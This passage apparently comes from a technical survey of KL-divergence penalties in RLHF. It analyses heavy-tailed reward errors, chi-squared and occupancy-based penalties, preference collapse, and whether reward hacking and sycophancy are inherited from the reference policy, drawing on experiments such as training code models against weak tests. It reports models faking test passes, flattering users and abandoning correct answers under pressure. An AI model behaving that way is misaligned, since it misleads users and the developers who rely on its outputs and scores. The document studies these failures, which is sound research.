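When scores have a light tail, extreme scores require much more KL divergence. If the probability of a score above x is e^(−x), producing scores above one million in 0.1% of responses requires about 1,000 nats instead of 0.02. No policy within 0.02 nats of the reference policy can raise the average score by more than about 0.2. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

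Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy reward are also a problem for methods that do not use KL divergence. Suppose a developer keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value of the kept responses to the reference policy's average, because the highest-scoring responses are then the ones with the largest errors.

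An explicit KL budget, such as the target Ziegler and colleagues used, may not help either. Kwa and colleagues imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it hacks and how extreme each hack is. They argue that once the average reward is already large, the model can make each hack more extreme and stay within the budget by lowering the quality of its responses, because hacking less often would reduce its reward much more. They consider this account plausible but do not prove it.

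These results concern which policies exist, but training may never find them, because a response with a probability of one in a trillion would almost never be sampled. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow during training, in which case true value might grow too.

The failure also requires rewards with no practical upper limit. Pass/fail tests and judges that score from 0 to 9 have one, so heavy tails cannot explain the hacking that Liu and colleagues saw. GRPO's standardisation also imposes a limit, even if one response in a group scores a million and the rest score zero. But limiting the reward does not stop a hack that already earns full marks at a low divergence, such as a fake test pass.

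Limiting the reward can create a new error if extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid a huge loss if its reward were the same for all losses beyond a certain size.

### The reward models they measured

Kwa and colleagues checked for heavy tails in two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, for the OpenAssistant model on random text and for Starling on the Llama responses. An outlier made Starling's scores on random text ambiguous. The Llama responses are the more relevant test, since no developer would use random text as a reference policy.

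Random samples give little information about the most extreme scores, so the researchers also ran an automated search for text that Starling would score highly. If a policy used the best text they found in 1% of its responses, its KL divergence would be about 13.35 nats, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.026. The text was so improbable under the Llama model that even rare use greatly increased the KL divergence, and its score was too low to make up for this. A better search might find more extreme scores, but these results do not suggest that current reward models make catastrophic Goodhart likely.

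The measurements don't explain why true reward eventually falls as a policy is optimised against a reward model, as Gao and colleagues found. This should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors are probably not independent.

In one constructed example, a reward model is accurate for very good and very bad responses but makes large errors, both positive and negative, on average ones. Almost all of the highest scores go to average responses that the reward model overrates, so strong optimisation selects mediocre responses even though the tails are light and the errors cancel out at every level of quality. Sycophancy could involve a similar dependence between error and quality if a reward model tends to overrate responses that endorse a false belief.

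### Changes in actions and changes in where they lead

A penalty might work better if it measured changes in which situations a policy reaches. The usual KL penalty compares the trained and reference policies' choices of action in the situations that the trained policy visits. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which calls the reference policy the "base policy", proposes comparing the two policies' occupancy measures instead. An occupancy measure describes how often a policy reaches a particular situation, or reaches it and then takes a particular action.

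One experiment uses a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy decides how much insulin to give. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy can give only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step and still, over time, move the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on individual actions stays small in this case, but a penalty on visited states grows as the glucose levels become abnormal.

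| Penalty in the glucose simulator | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| None | −599.0 |
| KL divergence over actions | −73.4 |
| KL divergence over visited states and actions | −48.9 |
| Reference policy, for comparison | −72.6 |

These are median results over five runs, using the best weight found for each penalty. The penalty on actions prevented the disaster but brought no improvement over the reference policy. The penalty on visited states and actions achieved most of the possible improvement, judging by the score of −43.4 for a policy trained directly on the true reward. Penalties based on visited states also did better in the paper's three other non-language environments, which simulated traffic control, a pandemic and a robot that waters tomatoes.

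When a language model writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, as Laidlaw and colleagues show. We can treat the prompt as the situation and the whole response as one action, with nothing happening afterwards. A penalty on visited states would therefore not reduce sycophancy in a single reply or stop a program from faking a test pass.

The distinction matters when a model holds a longer conversation or uses tools, because each action affects what the model sees next. Laidlaw and colleagues expected in 2024 that the two penalties would behave differently for such agents, but did not test any. A coding agent might change its choices slightly at each of 200 steps, adding 0.05 nats per step. The average looks negligible, but the total is 10 nats, enough for the agent to routinely reach a situation that the reference policy reaches once in 22,000 attempts.

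Part of the difference comes from averaging, because the penalty on actions in *Correlated Proxies* is an average over steps that gives less weight to later ones. If developers instead add up the log ratios over a complete interaction, the total KL divergence is always at least as large as the KL divergence over visited states, because each visited state is only part of the interaction that produced it. At the same β, switching from that total to visited states can't increase the penalty on a hack, but it can reduce the penalty on harmless changes, such as reaching a familiar situation by an unfamiliar route. This might let developers use a larger β.

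A penalty on visited states is also harder to compute. A language model outputs the probability of each token directly, but the probability of reaching a particular situation has to be estimated. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the trained policy's situations from the reference policy's, then used its output to estimate the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. The policy might exploit errors in this second network.

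### A distance that charges more for rare responses

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose replacing KL divergence with chi-squared (χ²) divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref over the trained model's outputs, whereas χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. A response that has become 10,000 times as common counts as 9.2 in the KL average and 10,000 in the χ² average.

Their argument for χ² is a guarantee about the true reward. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the reference policy's behaviour, with r above zero. If we measure each reward's improvement in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

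true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

If training raises the proxy reward by more than the square-root term, the true reward must also have risen. The researchers therefore maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ sets the penalty's strength. A better proxy allows a smaller λ.

The guarantee applies only to the average over all prompts. A reward model might rank responses well on most prompts but favour agreement when the prompt contains a false belief. The overall correlation would still be high, and the average true reward could rise while the policy became more sycophantic on those prompts.

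In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with the best weight for each penalty increased it to 16.81 with KL divergence and 16.94 with χ². The difference of 0.13 between the penalties is about half the standard deviation across KL runs, 0.27. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a well-chosen penalty of either kind can prevent a collapse than that χ² works better than KL. But in practice, developers would have to choose the weight without seeing the true reward.

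We can compare the two penalties on cheap hacks with the same division into hacking and other responses as before. If the trained model keeps the reference policy's proportions within each class, then

√χ² = |q − p| / √(p(1 − p)),

where p and q are the hack rates before and after training. Unlike KL divergence, this grows in a straight line as q rises above p. The best policy therefore either always hacks or leaves the hack rate unchanged. Hacking pays if λ is below the reward gap times √(p(1 − p)).

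| Reference probability of the hack | KL divergence of always hacking | √χ² of always hacking | λ needed to stop a hack with a reward gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.92 | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 9.9 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The χ² penalty is much better at stopping rare hacks. With λ = 0.05, a hack that starts at one in 10,000 stays there even if it earns 4 points more than an honest failure. The penalty also limits the effect of extreme scores better, because the average reward cannot rise by more than √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. This limit doesn't apply to the Pareto example, which has an infinite standard deviation, but many heavy-tailed distributions have a finite one.

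The χ² penalty does little about common hacks. At λ = 0.05, the optimal policy would always use a hack that has a 1% probability under the reference policy and a reward gap of 1. It would also always agree with a false belief if agreement has a 30% probability under the reference policy and scores 0.15 points higher than correction. Preventing that would require a λ of about 0.07. A KL penalty at β = 0.05 would do slightly better here, since the optimal policy would agree 90% of the time.

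The penalty is again the same for a legitimate skill as for a hack. The reference policy solves the hard problem described earlier once in 10,000 attempts. With a χ² penalty at λ = 0.05, that success rate doesn't change, whereas with a KL penalty at β = 0.05 it can rise to nearly 100%.

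## Which flaws of the reference policy does the penalty preserve, and why?

A penalty that keeps a rare skill rare can also keep a common flaw common. A derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) writes the closed-form optimum in logarithms, which makes the reason easy to see:

log π_opt(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β + a constant.

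The normalizing constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so training changes the relative probability of two responses only through the difference in their rewards, divided by β. If the reference policy gives a flawed response nine times as often as a sound one, the flawed response's log probability starts log 9, or 2.2 nats, higher. The two become equally likely only if the sound response's reward is 2.2β higher, which is 0.11 points at β = 0.05.

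### Flaws that don't affect the reward

Suppose that on some coding problem, 1% of the reference policy's responses pass the tests by a hack and 0.1% pass because they are correct. Both kinds earn a reward of 1, and all other responses earn 0. The reward adds the same 1/β to both log probabilities, so hacks stay ten times as likely as correct programs.

| Policy | Hacks | Correct programs | Share of passes that are hacks |
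|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.7% | 91% |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 57% | 5.7% | 91% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 91% | 9.1% | 91% |

No value of β raises the share of correct programs above 9.1%. A developer could miss this because the pass rate would climb from 1.1% to almost 100%. Even a spot check for correct programs might look encouraging, since they would become about 90 times as common.

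*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the general rule that the optimum keeps the reference policy's proportions within each level of reward. The paper also considers training in rounds, where each round's optimum becomes the next round's reference policy. Ten rounds at β = 0.5 would have the same effect as one round at β = 0.05. The pass rate would be much higher than after one round at β = 0.5, but hacks would still make up 91% of the passes.

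With β = 0, every policy that always passes is optimal, whatever its mixture of hacks and correct programs, and the mixture that emerges depends on how training unfolds. For any β above zero, the optimal policy produces hacks and correct programs in the same proportions as the reference policy.

Exact ties are common when the reward is pass or fail. A reward model rarely gives two texts the same score, but the rule also holds for groups of responses. If the scores of flawed and sound responses have the same distribution, the average of exp(r/β) is the same in both groups, so the share of flawed responses doesn't change. This covers any flaw that raters can't see or weren't asked to judge, as long as it doesn't correlate with something they reward or punish.

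Some social biases would also survive because they appear only in proportions across many outputs, and a reward that scores one output at a time cannot penalize a proportion. Suppose the reference policy makes the nurse a woman in 90% of its hospital stories, and raters judge only the plot and the writing. The optimal policy keeps the 90%. The reward could shift the balance only by scoring stories about male nurses higher. At β = 0.05, a lead of 0.11 points would produce an even split, but the same lead would produce 90% men on a prompt where the reference policy was already balanced.

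### Flaws that the reward discourages only slightly

A flaw can persist even when it lowers the reward. Suppose a flaw appears in 90% of the reference policy's responses and lowers the reward by 0.1 points. At β = 0.05, the odds of the flaw under the optimal policy are the reference odds divided by e², or about 7.4. The odds fall from 9:1 to about 1.2:1, so the optimal policy still has the flaw in 55% of its responses. The table gives the optimal rate for other reference rates, with the same 0.1-point deduction.

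| Rate under the reference policy | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 77% | 55% | 6% |
| 50% | 38% | 27% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 1.5% | 0.07% |

If the reward comes from human comparisons, a deduction of 0.1 means raters choose the response without the flaw 52.5% of the time. Deductions this small are likely for a flaw that most raters overlook or that comes with something they enjoy, such as a confident tone.

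At β = 0.05, the deduction would have to be 0.34 points to cut the flaw from 90% of responses to 1%. The developer could keep the deduction at 0.1 and lower β to about 0.015, but that would also make hacks easier to learn. A hack that starts in one in 10,000 responses needs a reward gap of 0.46 points to appear in most responses at β = 0.05, but only 0.14 points at β = 0.015.

Lowering β never removes a flaw completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, the optimal policy does too. The paper presents this as a safeguard because it prevents the model from collapsing onto a few outputs. For the 90% flaw, about one response in 2,450 is still flawed even at β = 0.01. That rate may be acceptable for a clumsy phrase, but not for dangerous medical advice in a product that answers millions of questions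 a day.

### Good responses that the reference policy almost never gives

If the reference policy gives the sound response once in a million attempts, a model that always gives it has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference. At β = 0.05, the reward for the sound response must be 0.69 points higher than for the flawed one before the optimal policy is more likely to give it.

If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too at any β above zero, because it multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β), which is finite. According to *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, the KL divergence is finite only if the trained policy gives zero probability wherever the reference policy does. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so a true zero should arise only if developers block certain tokens or discard the least likely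 ones.

In practice, sampling imposes a limit much sooner, as it does with very rare hacks. A run that samples 50,000 responses to a prompt has about a 5% chance of drawing a one-in-a-million response at least once.

A reference policy can also be too narrow to correct. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied this in control tasks, using a reference policy whose actions vary around an average. The researchers fixed the average at a level that achieved 60% of the best possible performance, then reduced the spread. As the spread approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and performance fell or stopped improving. With less spread, the same change in the average produces a larger divergence. If both policies follow bell curves with standard deviation σ, moving the average by d gives a divergence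 of d²/(2σ²), which for a one-unit move is 0.5 nats when σ is 1 and 50 nats when σ is 0.1.

Language models seem to become narrower in a similar way as developers train them further. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured how far a model's preferred answer to a multiple-choice question leads its second choice in log probability. Training after the base stage multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty, while accuracy mostly changed by only a few percentage points. The more confident the reference policy is in a wrong answer, the larger the reward gap needed to correct it. At β = 0.05, the right answer needs a reward 0.05 points higher to draw level with a wrong answer that leads by one nat, and 0.5 points higher if the wrong answer leads by ten nats.

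### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL penalty distorts the result even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Their argument concerns prompts with more than one acceptable answer, such as a request to suggest a drink. If some people prefer coffee and others prefer tea, Xiao and colleagues want the model to suggest each drink in proportion to the share of people who prefer it.

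Suppose raters prefer coffee to tea by 60 to 40, and the reference policy suggests coffee 10% of the time and tea the other 90%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, coffee's reward is log(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than tea's. At β = 1, the optimal policy's odds of suggesting coffee are the reference odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by 1.5, or 1 to 6, so it suggests coffee only 14% of the time. If the reference policy suggested each drink half the time, the optimal policy would suggest coffee 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference.

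Most of the β values mentioned so far are much smaller than 1 and produce the opposite error. At β = 0.05, the model suggests coffee 99.7% of the time, even though 40% of people prefer tea. A β of about 0.16 would give the desired 60%. But the same β would give 93% on a second prompt where people's preferences are also 60–40 but the reference policy is evenly split, so no single β matches people's preferences on both prompts.

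In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the model disregards a minority preference almost entirely. If the reference policy gives one of two answers all of the probability, so does the optimal policy, whatever people prefer. To see how often reference policies come close to this, the researchers sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared the probabilities within each pair. Very often, one response had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread.

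This experiment probably overstates the problem because it compared single texts, while users are affected by the total probability of all the ways to recommend each drink. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the imbalance comes from length, since a response's probability shrinks with every token. A long recommendation of tea can be far less probable than a short recommendation of coffee even if the model recommends tea half the time.

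According to Xiao and colleagues, replacing KL with another f-divergence, such as χ², doesn't remove the bias. An f-divergence averages some function f of the ratio π/π_ref over the reference policy's outputs. The optimal policy is then the reference probability times a factor that depends on the reward, and the choice of f changes only that factor. Two responses with equal rewards get equal factors, so they keep their reference odds under χ² just as under KL. The other divergences also add a bias of their own, because only KL gives the exponential factor that the Bradley–Terry model requires. With any other, the optimal policy can fail to match people's preferences even when β is 1 and the reference policy favors no response over another.

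Their formula omits the normalizing constant inside the factor, but this doesn't affect the argument about equal rewards. Their claim that collapse continues under every f-divergence is too strong, because the forward KL divergence is an f-divergence and stays finite when the trained model writes something the reference policy never would. A forward KL penalty can therefore let the trained model give probability to a high-reward response that had none under the reference policy. As the discussion of GRPO's estimator showed, it also permits rare hacks.

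Xiao and colleagues propose an alternative that drops the reference policy and rewards the model for varied output instead. In theory this matches people's preferences exactly, but OPT-1.3B began to write meaningless text when trained this way. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable each token is on average, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. They therefore restored the reference policy for responses to which it assigns low probability and removed its influence on the rest. The mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's then fell from 2.23 to 1.57 nats for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The reference probability that biases the choice between coffee and tea also keeps gibberish out, so it is hard to remove the bias without letting gibberish in.

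It makes sense for a model to match the split in people's preferences about drinks, but not about facts. If 60% of raters prefer a correct answer and 40% prefer a popular myth, the model shouldn't repeat the myth 40% of the time.

### Are base models already sycophantic?

Of these flaws, sycophancy has the most evidence about its origin. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user, including the user's views, and then asked for the model's own opinion. According to Yao and colleagues' account of the study, large base models already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's larger PaLM base models, and instruction tuning strengthened it. But that year, the researcher who writes as nostalgebraist repeated one of the Anthropic tests on OpenAI's base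 models and found little or no sycophancy.

Sharma and colleagues also qualified the finding about RLHF. They re-examined a 52-billion-parameter model from the Anthropic study and found that during reinforcement learning it became more sycophantic in its feedback on users' work and in its factual answers, but showed no clear trend in how often it repeated users' mistakes.

Yang and colleagues also tested the base models of their three families. The table gives the range across the families at each stage.

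| Test | Base models | After supervised fine-tuning | Final models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 92–94% |
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 59–78% | 51–61% | 43–68% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user in personal advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–87% |

A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50% on the opinion test, so the base models clearly lean towards agreement. Their high scores under pressure are harder to interpret, because a base model may also change its answer without pressure. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user reply with a neutral remark. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B, one of the three families in the table, reversed the verdict with an average probability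 of 46%.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the conflicting studies. They tested 13 models from five families and distinguished two kinds of sycophancy. In one, the prompt contains a claim about the answer, such as "I think the answer is B". In the other, the model answers first and the user then objects.

Every base model shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and it shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. The researchers chose ten comparisons of this sort and tested them in every family on four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the difference had the same direction in the base model and in the fully trained model built from it. However, much of the shift has nothing to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about which answer is correct, yet it had at least half the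 effect of the professor's claim.

However, the base models mostly kept their correct answers when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Two of the three that could take the test gave up no more than 20%, even among the answers they held least firmly. After further training, most models gave up more than half of their least firmly held answers, and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. By this measure, the habit of backing down comes from training after pretraining. Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies, and Yang and colleagues found that the base model gave up 59% of its correct answers. Their tests used up to four rounds of increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with invented arguments and citations, so the two results need not conflict.

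In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a nearly opposite conclusion about claims in the prompt. They counted the questions on which a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer or a set of wrong examples, changed a model's answer from the correct one to the wrong one the cue favoured. The base Llama-3.1-8B model had 11 such questions, and the instruction-tuned version had about 5,950. In four of the five model families, the base model's count was under 5% of its tuned version's.

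These are counts, not rates, so a base model that seldom answered the plain question correctly would also score low. In the fifth family, Qwen2.5, the base model gave in more often than the instruction-tuned one (5,580 questions compared with about 3,680). Qwen2.5's developers had used earlier assistant models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may explain the exception, but they couldn't test it.

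Base models may represent a suggestion internally without acting on it. Gupta and colleagues tried to predict, from a base model's internal activity, which prompts would mislead its instruction-tuned version. For suggested answers, their predictor scored 0.70, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.54 when they removed the suggestion from the prompt. For the other cues, the base models' activity contained almost no such signal. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the components of Llama-3.1-8B that carry a stated opinion through the network were already present in the base model. After instruction tuning, the ten strongest early components had more than twice as large an effect.

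The dispute also depends on what counts as a base model. Huang and Cai followed 30 training lineages from 10 model families through 741 checkpoints and measured how much more likely a model was to reverse a verdict when the user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, after the developers had added instruction-style data late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it varied between 8 and 26 points during pretraining without a clear trend, and supervised fine-tuning then raised it from 10 to 27. A modern base model may therefore have learned to play an assistant before post-training begins, which would make it a poor comparison with the base models of 2022.

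In RLHF, though, the reference policy is usually a supervised fine-tuned model, and the evidence on these models is more consistent. In tests by Yang and colleagues, fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Among the models derived from Llama-3.1-8B that Yao, Parihar and colleagues studied, the fine-tuned model backed down most readily, and preference training made it firmer. The reference policy therefore often has plenty of sycophancy for a KL penalty to preserve. None of these studies varied β, so they can't separate the penalty's effect from that of a reward that was neutral towards sycophancy or encouraged it.

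A similar average also doesn't mean that the same flaws survived. Huang and Cai checked whether a base model's behaviour predicts which questions its descendant will give in on. When training included supervised fine-tuning, knowing how the base model responded to pressure reduced the prediction error by at most 15%. For five versions of OLMo 3 7B trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, a slightly broader measure reduced it by 33% to 94%. Reinforcement learning seems to preserve more of the starting model's particular weaknesses than supervised fine-tuning does. This fits the theory of inheritance, but the KL penalty may not be the cause, because reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting point even without one.

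### The same mechanism preserves good behaviour

Developers often want the penalty to preserve the reference policy's behaviour. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists protecting desirable behaviour during fine-tuning as one of the two usual reasons for a KL penalty. Dymetman points out that without a penalty, the objective depends only on the expected reward and not on the starting model. This raises the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones.

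The penalty also preserves the reference policy's virtues, by the same calculations. Suppose the reference policy refuses 99% of requests for help with a crime, and helping mistakenly earns 0.1 points more than refusing. With no penalty, the optimal policy always helps. At β = 0.05, it still refuses 93% of the time, although it now helps with seven requests in 100 instead of one. If both earn the same reward, the refusal rate stays at 99%. The equal-reward rule also preserves variety. When several good answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps all of them in their original proportions, whereas training on reward alone tends to converge on one.

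A KL penalty can also limit unwanted generalisation, where training on a narrow task changes behaviour elsewhere. Persona-preserving regularisation used it to keep a learned hack from spreading to other prompts. Developers could instead mix examples of good behaviour into the training data, but a model can learn to copy the style of those examples without keeping the broader trait. A KL penalty on the same prompts compares the model's whole range of responses with the reference policy's, so it also discourages changes that the examples don't cover.

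How well a KL penalty protects against a flawed reward depends on how good the reference policy is. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) accept that training with the penalty can produce a good language model despite a flawed reward if the reference policy performs well enough. They designed their own method for tasks such as traffic control and pandemic policy, where a developer may not have a good reference policy to start from.

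## Are errors after training inherited from the reference policy or amplified?

At the closed-form optimum, each prompt's passing responses contain the same share of errors after training as before, so the errors are inherited. In Countdown-Code, training amplified tampering that had been rare. Experiments from 2026 support both outcomes, but few researchers varied the KL penalty, so we can learn little about it from most of them.

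### Training against weak tests

The best evidence for inheritance comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang studied MBPP, a public collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task, which catch many wrong programs that the original tests accept. Zhang trained one set of models with the original tests as the reward and another with only the extra tests, and kept everything else the same. Each set had five runs with different random seeds, each using GRPO for 400 steps on 250 tasks.

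The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Zhang then repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A false positive here is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones.

Zhang preregistered the experiment by writing down the main questions and decision rules before collecting the data. Results that answer those questions are confirmatory. Results from analyses Zhang chose after seeing the data are exploratory and deserve less confidence, because anyone who tries enough analyses will find some patterns by chance.

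The main confirmatory result is that training on the weak tests did little measurable harm to ability on new tasks. On 292 held-out tasks, all scored with the extra tests, the Qwen models trained on the extra tests passed 0.20 percentage points more often than those trained on the original tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance to count a gap below 1.5 points as benign. All three model families met this standard over the full set of tasks, although Llama's results on the MBPP tasks alone were too uncertain to meet it.

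The false-positive rate also stayed flat, another confirmatory result. In the Qwen runs that used the original tests, false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no detectable trend. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek.

To see whether 400 steps was too short, Zhang preregistered new 800-step runs for the DeepSeek and Llama models, with three seeds each. The runs showed no growth in the share of GRPO groups where every passing program was a false positive. The DeepSeek runs could have detected a fairly small rise, but the Llama runs would probably have missed a rise of four points over the whole run.

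Zhang could also predict which tasks would produce false positives. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the fraction that failed the extra ones. This fraction had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the task's share of false positives during training. On tasks where the initial samples included a false positive, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

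| Result | Status | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between false positives before and during training | Confirmatory | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false positives on tasks flagged before training, in points | Confirmatory | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Share of false positives that are genuinely wrong code | Exploratory | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |
| Held-out advantage of extra tests on flagged tasks, in points | Exploratory | 1.60 | −1.39 | Positive but uncertain |

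The last row is the only sign that weak tests damaged learning on particular tasks, and the direction of the effect differs between model families. Even for Qwen, five tasks account for 60% of the total gap.

### Were the errors there before training?

A correct program can fail the extra tests. For example, one MBPP task asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. The extra tests take their expected answers from a sample solution that contains a bug, so for "Aaa" they require 0 when the right answer is 1. Zhang therefore checked all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs against written rules that exclude such cases. By this count, 47.57% were incorrect programs, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%.

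The first version of the rules gave 68.84%, and the figure fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. Each new exclusion could only lower the figure, so revising the rules could not have inflated it. For the DeepSeek replication, Zhang also preregistered a minimum share of 10%. The finding that the share is large is therefore confirmatory for DeepSeek, though its exact size is exploratory.

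Zhang then looked for the same errors in the untrained models. On 11 tasks, the trained models' false positives kept giving a characteristic output. Zhang drew new programs from the three untrained models, kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and counted how many gave that output. On nine of the 11 tasks, the output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' false positives. With two other ways of pooling the samples, this was true on seven and ten tasks.

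The comparison is exploratory, and it isn't entirely about errors. Under Zhang's own rules, the extra tests are at fault for every false positive on two of the 11 tasks. The untrained and trained models share a tendency to write particular programs that get different results on the two sets of tests, and only some of those programs contain bugs.

Still, the programs show little sign of a learned trick. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 genuinely wrong programs differed from one another, and a search through the false positives of all three families found no signs of deliberate hacking. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made rather than teaching them new ones.

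Selection was enough to make the training scores misleading. The Qwen models trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more training reward than those trained on the extra tests, but they had no matching advantage on held-out tasks.

### Inheritance without a penalty

Zhang set β to zero and used no reference policy. The errors kept their share without a KL penalty, so this inheritance can't be evidence that a penalty preserves errors. The equal-reward rule doesn't explain it either, because that rule describes the optimum when β is above zero.

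Part of the explanation is probably that GRPO gives every passing program in a group the same advantage, whether or not it is correct. Training could still have favoured errors in some groups. In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so only false positives received a positive advantage. But the models also changed little. Their pass rate on held-out MBPP tasks rose by less than three points, and a model that stays close to its starting point will keep most of its errors with or without a penalty.

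Longer or faster training without a penalty need not preserve the proportions. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, work out what happens to two passing responses to the same prompt if training takes many tiny steps and prompts don't affect one another. The logarithm of their odds changes at a rate proportional to

(π₁ − π₂) × (1 − V),

where π₁ and π₂ are the two responses' probabilities and V is the pass rate on that prompt. As in Rad and colleagues' model, the more common response pulls ahead, and the change slows as the pass rate approaches 100%. An error that starts out more common than the correct answer would therefore gain on it. A KL penalty would oppose this drift.

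Li and colleagues also point out that the share of false positives across all prompts is a flawed measure of inheritance, because it can change even when the ratio of correct answers to false positives on each prompt stays the same. Suppose a model answers an easy prompt correctly 90% of the time and never gives an accepted wrong answer. On a hard prompt, it gives the correct answer 5% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 5% of the time. False positives are then 5% of all accepted answers. If training makes every answer pass but preserves the ratio on each prompt, half of the accepted answers to the hard prompt are still false positives, but the overall share rises to 25%. Errors appear to have grown fivefold, although the model inherited the same ratio on each prompt.

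Zhang's flat overall share is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but the task-level results support it. The correlation with the check before training was 0.77 early in training and 0.76 late, and Zhang found almost no growth on individual tasks.

### How training on one prompt changes the answer to another

Li and colleagues built a task small enough that they could calculate every response's probability exactly. Their model, a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, answers the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 with a two-digit number from 00 to 99. On each problem, the verifier accepts the right answer and one particular wrong answer.

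The verifier always accepts exactly one wrong answer for each of the 64 problems. The researchers varied how many problems share the same wrong answer, from a different one for each problem to a single one, such as 13, for all 64. A developer who checked the verifier's error rate would therefore find no difference between these two extremes.

The starting model, which the paper calls its "base model", came from supervised training on examples that included some of the accepted wrong answers. It answered correctly 44.1% of the time. On average across problems, 12.8% of its accepted responses were wrong, a share called the hack fraction. If training preserved the proportions of right and wrong answers among each problem's accepted responses, the hack fraction would stay at 12.8%.

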